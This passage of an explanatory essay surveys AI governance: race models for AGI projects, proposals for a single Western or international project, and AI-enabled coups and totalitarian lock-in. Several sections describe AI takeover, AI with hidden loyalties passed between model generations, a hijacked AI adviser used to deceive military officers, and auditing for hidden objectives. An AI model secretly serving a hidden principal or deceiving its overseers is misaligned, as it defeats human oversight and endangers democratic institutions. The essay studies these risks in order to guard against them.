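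### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently, without defending it. He cited an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as an example of an argument for the hypothesis, but criticised its model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model escapes his criticism. It does supply a mechanism for the fall in risk, but it assumes that governments will behave like the planner in its equations, and they may not.

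Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to how people calculate the value of reducing such risks. One mistake is to treat a small change in cumulative risk as a small achievement. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, and calculated that cutting the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would have enormous value. Thorstad shows that humanity has even that small a chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk per century is below about 1.6 in a million. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, and nobody alive today controls the risk in the distant future.

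Another mistake is to ignore background risk. An earlier study estimated that spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1% might cost between about $0.13 and $5 per year of life saved, on its most favourable assumptions. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction each century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, because many of the future lives saved by preventing a plague would be lost to another cause of extinction.

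The third mistake Thorstad identifies is about population. Calculations of how bad extinction would be often assume a constant population of one billion or ten billion far into the future, but he points out that standard demographic models give a significant chance of well under a billion. His method of counting adds up everyone's wellbeing, so preventing extinction is worth less if fewer people would live in the future.

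By the same method, shrinking humanity to protect it would have to cut the risk of extinction sharply to make up for having fewer people in each century. At a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries. With a tenth of the people, it would have to complete forty to contain as many years of life, so the risk would have to fall to about 2.4% per century. Someone who cares only that humanity survives, and not how many people get to live, can ignore the lost years of life, but they matter to anyone who wants to protect humanity because of the vast number of future lives.

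### Depopulation in *After the Spike*

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make a broader case against welcoming population decline in their book *After the Spike* (2025). They argue that fewer births change population size too slowly to solve urgent problems such as climate change, and that people can do much more by changing what they burn and build. For example, they cite China, where particulate pollution fell by about half in the decade after 2013 while the population grew by tens of millions.

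They also argue that people benefit from one another's existence. A vaccine or a better battery helps everyone once somebody invents it, and a larger population has more potential inventors and more customers to share the cost of development. They want the world's population to stabilise rather than keep shrinking, but reject coercion as a way to achieve this.

Spears and Geruso's point about timing applies even more strongly to AI, which may become dangerous within a few years. Their point about ideas is less decisive, because someone who expects the next important invention to be catastrophic could accept everything they say about inventors and conclude that the world should have fewer of them. The reply has to be that defences come from the same pool of inventors, as in the examples above. Their book is better evidence that a large population brings prosperity than that it brings safety.

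### When AI systems do the research

All this assumes that researchers are people. If AI systems can do the same work, R in the ideas equation becomes the total number of human and AI researchers. If one person in a thousand does research, a world of eight billion people has eight million researchers and a world of eight million has 8,000, which is 99.9% fewer. If each world also has 100 million AI researchers of equal ability, the totals are 108 million and just over 100 million, so the same fall in population reduces the research workforce by only about 7%.

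Growiec and Prettner explain why the change could be abrupt. As long as some essential task needs a person, people and machines complement each other and the supply of people limits growth. An AI that designs a thousand drugs a day is of limited use if a human scientist has to check each one. Once machines can do every essential task, they can replace people, and growth depends on how fast the economy accumulates computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner suggest growth could then reach 20% to 30% a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, similarly conclude that automating all production would greatly raise growth, and that automating research would let machines improve themselves.

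An AI workforce that lost nine-tenths of its computers and then grew 25% a year would return to its old size in about ten years. Human populations can't recover nearly that fast. Demographic momentum also keeps them from shrinking quickly without mass death, whereas a government could close a data centre in an afternoon. Once AI does the research, limiting the supply of chips would therefore be a better way to slow research than limiting births.

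Population would still matter until the last essential human task was automated. After that, a very small society that still had enough chips could use AI systems to research defences, so it might not suffer from the shortage of human scientists. But it would depend on AI systems to check other AI systems, and very few people would be able to tell whether those checks worked.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for the wealth that AI might bring. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. If nobody could reduce it to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all, provided there is a limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's lives. If there is no limit, the planner may accept the risk but would still pay heavily to reduce it.

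Wealth can do only so much for people when γ is above 1, which is also the condition that makes growth safe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The two papers start from a similar view of wealth, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour acceleration, while Growiec and Prettner may favour abstaining. They differ mainly about the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns a hazard that a rich society can gradually remove by spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner are concerned with an AI takeover, which they expect to be irreversible. If they are right, people would have to get the AI's goals right on the first critical attempt, and becoming rich afterwards would not help.

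Growiec and Prettner also expect automated research to concentrate power. Human experts can't be copied, but whoever has the best AI can run copies of it on every available computer and use them to help build an even better one. They think one such system might eventually dominate the rest, even if several appeared at about the same time. The number of researchers could therefore rise into the billions while a single person or AI made the decisions.

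## A single Western AGI project

Automated research might leave one AI system dominant without anyone planning it. Some people favor deliberately creating a single developer by merging the companies now competing to build AGI in the United States and allied countries. The world's population would stay the same, but fewer actors would hold the most dangerous technology and, unless the project were carefully designed, fewer people would decide what to do with it.

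### Forms the project could take

The best-known version is a government programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the growth model described earlier, predicted in 2024 that officials in Washington would be considering such a programme by 2026 or 2027, and that they would decide to start it. He wanted democracies to have superintelligence first because he expected it to give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman, 2024, which opposes the idea). The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, asked whether to merge OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic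 and Google, since the United States had run one Manhattan Project, not three.

Other proposals would have several countries run the project together. People often suggest CERN, the European physics laboratory, as the model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network, because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

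In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty under which nine founding countries would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Releasing the model's files, deploying it or changing the values it is trained to follow would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the Americans tried to take over. The project would therefore be one actor, but its largest decisions would need the agreement of several countries.

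A public-private version could keep the project in a company. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines an "AGI Corp" whose shares people and governments all over the world could buy. In one variant, the US government subsidises the company, obstructs its competitors and lets it buy them. Bostrom doesn't choose between this and having several such companies, but he argues against nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live outside the United States. He compares nationalisation with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient would be about 0.96 if Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and the rich would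 hold most of the shareholder votes.

### Where the plans stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the American AI companies were still separate. The closest thing to a national programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it unites 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and national laboratories to apply AI to science. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* repeats a comparison with the Manhattan Project, but gives the budget as $1 billion, half of it from Japan. The frontier AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding, according to *Soft nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay argues that the government is unlikely to consolidate an industry of that size, and will more probably gain control of the companies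 gradually, through many separate policies.

Part-ownership has support on both the left and the right. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that in June 2026 both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were open to the government owning part of the AI companies. The same week, the R Street Institute published Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argued against government control or ownership. Thierer regards calls for either as a reaction that every major technology provokes. Part-ownership would not require a merger, since a government could own a tenth of each of five separate companies.

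Others want to go further, for reasons unlike Aschenbrenner's. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control, but only if investors abandon them. Both proposals start from distrust of concentrated power, yet would give more of it to the federal government. The early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of AI, described in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, suggests that giving the government this power is a real worry.

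### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard mathematical argument for having fewer teams. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

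A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. A larger µ means that skill counts for more relative to risk-taking, because cutting corners gains little when capabilities differ widely.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a successful rival. But if it was going to win anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams go on cutting corners until the gain and the cost are equal:

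s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, they take full precautions. Extra teams make things worse because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Racing also halves the expected payoff for each of the two teams, from 0.5 if both took full precautions to 0.25, by the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model. A team with no rivals would have no reason to take less than full precautions, so in this model a complete merger removes the risk.

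Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two examples.

| What teams know | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams | µ = 1, e = 1: five teams | µ = 5, e = 0.5: two teams | µ = 5, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
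| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

When teams know everyone's capability, adding teams always raises the danger, because the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and leads are smaller when there are more teams. If teams know no one's capability, adding teams doesn't raise the danger until there are more than µ/e of them. For example, with µ at 5 and e at 0.5, ten teams can race safely, but an eleventh brings the chance of disaster to 9%.

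Extra teams can make the race safer only when each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. Weak teams then take risks and strong ones don't, so a disaster usually requires every team to be weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two. Skill also has to matter a great deal for extra teams to help. With e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk only if µ is above about 3.8.

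In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was closest to the case in which no team knows how capable any team is, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now test one another's released models, so the case in which every team knows this may fit better. Extra teams don't reduce the danger in either case, which favours a merger.

If Western companies merged, however, they would still be racing China. Suppose three Western companies and one Chinese project are racing, none of them knows anyone's capability, µ is 1 and e, the hostility between racers, is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%. If the three companies merge and nothing else changes, it falls to zero. But if the race becomes a contest between two states and e doubles to 1, the chance returns to 50%. In this case the risk depends only on e × n, which stays the same when the number of racers, n, halves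 and e doubles.

The model also assumes that full precautions guarantee safety and that a successful AI is worth the same to its builders whatever they do to everyone else. It therefore can't account for the danger of a dictatorship, which is the main objection to a single project.

There is a little experimental evidence on racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe moves sped up a player's progress but raised the chance of a setback if that player won. Falling behind drove players to take risks. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also harm everyone else, so real developers might have even less reason to be careful.

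### Forethought on racing, power and security

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how one Western project or several would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the gain might be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them seem responsible.

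A single project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling Western computing power should lengthen the American lead, which would give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

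Forethought is more definite about power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also be closer to the government. A president could work closely with one company but not with ten, and the project and the government might stop acting as checks on each other. This would all make it easier for a few people to seize power permanently.

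The law could reduce these dangers by letting other companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But a government can repeal such rules. Competition is a more reliable protection because competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

Information security here mainly means stopping thieves from copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, though the government could also protect several companies without merging them. A single project would be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come sooner. If it were very large, it would also have many employees and buildings for spies to exploit. Forethought expects that weights would be harder to steal from a single project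 but that China would try harder to get them. A merger would therefore do more to stop terrorists and small states than to stop China.

Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Its best guess is "probably net bad", because centralising would concentrate power. It would change its mind if, for instance, only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation had no real prospect of restraining a race between companies. It also thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

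Whether to merge Western AGI projects depends largely on how likely an AI takeover is, so people who agree about a merger's effects could still disagree about whether to have one. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a merger would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship from 5% to 10%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover starts at 10%, the merger removes two percentage points of that risk and adds five of dictatorship, so it does more harm than good. If the risk of takeover starts at 50%, the merger removes ten points and is worth it.

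### The One Ring

Owen Cotton-Barratt compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which could be used to dominate the world but corrupted people who tried to use it for good. He presents only the case against centralisation and accepts that somebody might still have good reason to pursue such a project.

Part of his objection would hold even if the project used its power well. Everyone else would live at its mercy, which he thinks is bad in itself, just as it is bad to be a slave even if the master is kind. It is legitimate to gain influence by selling useful things or persuading people to share one's values, but not by suddenly becoming able to overrule every country on Earth, although the consent of citizens would help. An international coalition would be better than one company or country, but citizens may not have time to consent if AI advances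 very quickly.

He also argues that most people behave fairly well partly because they depend on others who have about as much power as they do. On his account, power corrupts people by freeing them from needing anyone's help or approval. A powerful organisation is also likely to attract people who want power, so good founders don't guarantee good successors.

Having several projects would reduce the problem, because each would have to take account of the others. Cotton-Barratt warns that they might collude, and that even three projects would still be a great concentration of power. Forethought suggests that a single project could license its models to many companies, but he doubts this would be enough, since whoever controlled the licences could withdraw them.

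### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman object to states racing to build superintelligence, whether one organisation or ten do the work. They accept the assumptions of people who want to race, but argue that these assumptions are reasons not to. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act to protect their own survival.

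On these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, since it might make their nuclear weapons useless. They would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals failed to understand superintelligence, if it could hide an enormous project, or if its rivals thought they could win the race. In the last case the race would be close, and the United States might lose.

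If nobody attacked, the builders might lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to defeat the armies of a great power could also defeat the state that built it. A decisive advantage would also require a very rapid jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with slow progress, and the AI would be hardest to control during such a jump. If the builders kept control, they would have gained power over their own country in secret and in a hurry, and democratic checks could hardly restrain it.

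Advocates of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this reasoning and objects that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that people may overestimate the prize. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and races only if it expects the other to. Invented scores, with 4 as the best outcome for the United States, show the difference.

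| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 1 + 3p on average to the United States and racing is worth 2 + p, so holding back is better when p is above one half. Inspections that made each side fairly confident that the other would hold back could therefore prevent the race. If the 3 and the 4 in the table were swapped, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would do better by racing even if it were certain that China would hold back.

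The argument depends on leaders ranking the outcomes this way. A president who thinks that engineers will keep control and that China wouldn't dare attack may prefer to win alone. The White House's website says of the race for superintelligence, "We intend to win it." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unbearable. Katzke and Futerman's hope for inspections also depends on inspectors being able to tell superintelligence projects apart from civilian AI easily. That was more plausible for a secret government programme than for companies that sell their frontier models to the public.

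### What supporters can reply

Supporters of a single project can point out that the United States is already racing. Several American companies that all want to build superintelligence may look about as threatening to the Chinese government as one. If the US government agreed to stop, it could halt a single project with one order, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. Supporters can therefore accept much of *The Manhattan Trap* and still argue that a merger would make a treaty easier.

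Supporters of a single project can also use the One Ring argument against competition. Competition may leave one company far ahead of the rest, and its owner would then hold that power without having been elected or having agreed to any constitution. An official project could at least have a legal charter, outside auditors and foreign partners from the start. Some people go further and say that rising training costs make centralisation inevitable. Forethought disagrees, arguing that a second company can still make a profit if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, and that the government could require the leader to sell access to models almost as good as its best.

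Supporters can also design the project to be cautious. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government-run project should keep reassessing how hard it is to control systems cleverer than people, stay able to abandon rapid development and plan early for the world after AGI. It would also have to report regularly to senior officials. This is sensible, but those officials would be the ones who wanted to win, and the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent. As Bostrom notes, only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman didn't hear of it while he was vice president.

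MacAskill's international project is a better answer to the fear of dictatorship, because foreign governments could stop the Americans from taking sole control. He tentatively thinks such a project is the best realistic option, but he still sees a risk that it would concentrate power more and make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies would. The kill switches would protect the other founders only until somebody disabled them or copied the model elsewhere.

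### Several projects under common rules

A central body could stop companies from cutting corners to beat one another without a merger. Forethought suggests that several companies could continue to develop AI but would need the body's approval to train any significantly more capable system. The body would not own the most powerful AI in the world, so a corrupt official there would have much less to seize.

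*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could achieve. Gan models three companies during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market, but all three share the risk of catastrophe.

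In his main scenario, the racing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule held them all to the pace that was best for them jointly, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Forcing every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety without slowing down would lower the chance only to about 54%. In the model, slower companies have more time to learn how to make AI safe before the most dangerous stage.

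Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures. A rule can give three companies the same reason to be careful that one merged company would have, while leaving all three to check one another. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals only partly slow down.

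Like Armstrong and colleagues, he finds that more companies make the total risk higher, but his result about openness seems to differ greatly from theirs. If every company published its discoveries at once, nobody could get ahead, and in his model the companies would slow to the coordinated pace. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind will hurry, but companies that share the technology itself have nothing to race for. Real companies would publish late or keep some results back. Full publication would also give terrorists access to the discoveries, and the model doesn't cover misuse.

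The AI Futures Project's recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, combines common rules with a deal between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to develop AI slowly and safely. According to the summary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. It aims to prevent both a loss of control and a monopoly held by a few executives or officials. Like most treaties to limit AI, it would need inspectors who could find any large data centre in the world.

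American policy in late 2026 includes parts of this middle position. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September, provides for internal and external audits. But the accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself at the end of November. OpenAI's leaders asked for shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, as Gan's model would predict for companies caught in a race.

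A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license advanced models from every developer, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill was still in committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A licensing department could favour some developers or come under the influence of the companies it oversees. Congress could correct either problem more easily than it could take superintelligence away from a project that already had it.

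The main weakness of a purely Western merger is that, like a purely American rule, it would not bind China. Some researchers would therefore start with international limits and move to a joint project later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one condition for ending such limits, since it could balance development against safety research without a race. The paper concedes that this might take unprecedented cooperation, and that a successful project could become very powerful compared with any single signatory country.

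## AI-enabled coups: how control by a few becomes a catastrophic risk

A very powerful international project would be less frightening if it still depended on thousands of people who might refuse to obey. So far every ruler has depended on such people. A dictator can't arrest a crowd, collect taxes and run the railways by himself, so he has to get others to do it by paying, persuading or frightening them. If AI could do their work, one person or a small group might seize a country and keep it permanently, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

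### How refusal has stopped coups

In March 1920, several thousand rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor of Germany. Most of the army's senior commanders refused to fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. Kapp held the government buildings, but he couldn't govern. Millions of workers went on strike, which left Berlin without trams or electricity. Many civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days.

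The army's inaction helped Kapp, and many plotters count on other forces not intervening. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) put the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten were enough in Ghana in 1981, because other forces did not intervene. Mature democracies hardly ever have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

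Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each with a 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI lets the plotter succeed with only five officers, the chance rises to 77%. Needing many helpers makes a plot less likely to succeed, by the same arithmetic that makes a large number of potential attackers dangerous. But real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and people who would otherwise have opposed a plot may join it if it looks certain to win.

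Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Elites and workers have always needed each other, but capable AI and humanoid robots could end that dependence. A country's military strength would no longer depend on how many people it had, and its elite would have less reason to pay for public schools or support people who had lost their jobs. The power to strike might pass to AI companies, which could threaten a country by cutting off software it relied on. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. If it happened, a large population would protect people much less than it did in 1920.

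### What AI would change

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. To estimate how many AI workers one company could run in 2030, they take the computing power the largest company might have, about 10^23 operations per second, and divide it by estimates of what a human brain uses, which range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion workers, and even a million tireless experts would be a very large staff for a conspiracy.

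One danger is an AI workforce that obeys only the head of the institution it works for. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A president who is commander-in-chief has a plausible reason to want military robots to follow his orders. In a tense period, the army might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. Good instructions for such a conflict are also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the legislature may both claim to be acting lawfully, and a machine may have less information about recent events than a human officer would, which makes it easier to fool.

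Copies of one model are also poor checks on one another. A million robots that run the same model will probably all obey an order or all refuse it, so together they provide only one chance of refusal. This could help democracy, because if the model reliably refused illegal orders, a plotter could not use any of the robots.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that deployed it while working for somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If companies use AI to develop its successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the military buys. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier once AI replaces the human developers who might notice and object. Detection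 methods may also improve, so it is unclear whether hidden loyalties will be easier or harder to conceal on balance.

Even if no army adopted AI, a few people could gain an enormous advantage from AI that nobody else had. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, came out three years before ChatGPT. If progress were that fast, a company four months ahead of its rivals might have far better tools than they did.

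Such a lead may not last. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so developers with less money could often match the leaders after a year or two. But a plotter who needed only a few weeks could act before they caught up.

These dangers can combine. A CEO whose AI staff openly obey him could use them to make later systems secretly loyal to him. A head of state with the best AI adviser could ask it how to persuade the army to buy obedient robots.

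### Who could do it, and how

Davidson and colleagues are most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They don't say how many of these people would want to seize power. They think the person most likely to seize power would start with a much more modest goal.

In one scenario, a government has taken control of all advanced AI, and the president is one of a few officials who can use its best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, he takes over some of the army's robots, disables the rest and imposes martial law. In another, a company automates its staff's jobs and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones and declares himself head of state. This second scenario is harder to believe, because the government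 would have to let the company grow that strong before acting.

A coup might not need robots. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army whose officers nearly all consult the same AI adviser. Plotters gain control of it and use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This seems one of the more plausible scenarios, since coups often succeed by looking inevitable, and human soldiers could still carry it out.

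An elected leader might also dismantle democracy gradually. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI, a leader could watch far more people and prosecute opponents for offences that officials normally ignore. He could also replace the staff of an electoral commission with AI loyal to him.

Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but don't give an overall probability. The scenarios describe what could happen, so their detail is not evidence that any of them is likely.

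### The recommended safeguards

They recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or give AI systems hidden loyalties. They also recommend that no single official command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies use AI from several independent developers.

Outside auditors would check for hidden loyalties, and they would need more than chat access to a model. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Companies should also divide development among several teams and record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that they notice if somebody alters it.

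Davidson and colleagues would share different capabilities with different people.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking | People who defend critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and planning | The public where this is safe, and otherwise many bodies, including all political parties |

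They most want to avoid one person or group having sole access. They warn that giving nobody access can lead to the same result, because anyone who got round the safeguards would have no rival with similar tools. For the same reason, they oppose merging AI projects unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

A leader who wanted power could try to remove all these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. This is only partly reassuring, because the government can threaten the supplier, switch to another or nationalise it. Their better reply is that many people would take power if it were easy to get but wouldn't work for years to get it. Safeguards could stop such people just by removing the easy opportunities.

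### How a regime might become permanent

Most dictatorships eventually end, so a coup does not by itself produce lock-in. Totalitarian states, the dictatorships that try to control every part of life, have typically fallen because of war, resistance and failed succession, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum.

AI could make resistance much harder. Secret police have always had more recordings and letters than their officers could go through, but AI could examine all of them and send a drone as soon as a wanted face appeared on camera. If AI replaced the officers, there would be nobody in the force who might warn a cousin or let a prisoner escape. A general strike like the one that defeated Kapp would achieve little if machines kept the trams running.

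The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession matters more. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers whether a future totalitarian regime could last far longer than those of the twentieth century. In passages that appeared on Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that such regimes need successors who believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, a regime must either let its future leaders learn from them, which may destroy their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from.

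According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. He also challenged Bostrom's case for stronger global governance directly, warning that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one.

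In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain how AGI might solve the succession problem. People could record a ruler's values in a digital file, keep many copies and repair damaged copies from intact ones. AI built to pursue those values could then apply them to new situations, whereas a written constitution depends on human judges who may come to disagree with it. If the same AI ran the army and police, it could also put down attempts to change the system. They attribute the instability of past institutions partly to foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social changes that favoured new values. An AI regime with no foreign rivals might avoid all of these, and they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

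Several of these premises are disputable. North Korea, which borders a rich democracy, has passed power from father to son twice since 1994, so a regime may manage succession without new technology. Caplan's fear of world government also depends on how likely such a government is to become totalitarian, and Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic republic.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires AI that keeps pursuing the goals its makers chose. If nobody can build that, the ruler may also lose control of the AI, which would end his regime as well as everyone else's freedom. Davidson and colleagues note that foreign powers could prevent lock-in if the plotters controlled only one country. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* concludes that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. But a regime that nobody could remove for a century would still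 be a catastrophe for everyone who spent their whole life under it.

### How experts rate the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The study had three rounds in late 2025 and covered the five years to late 2030.

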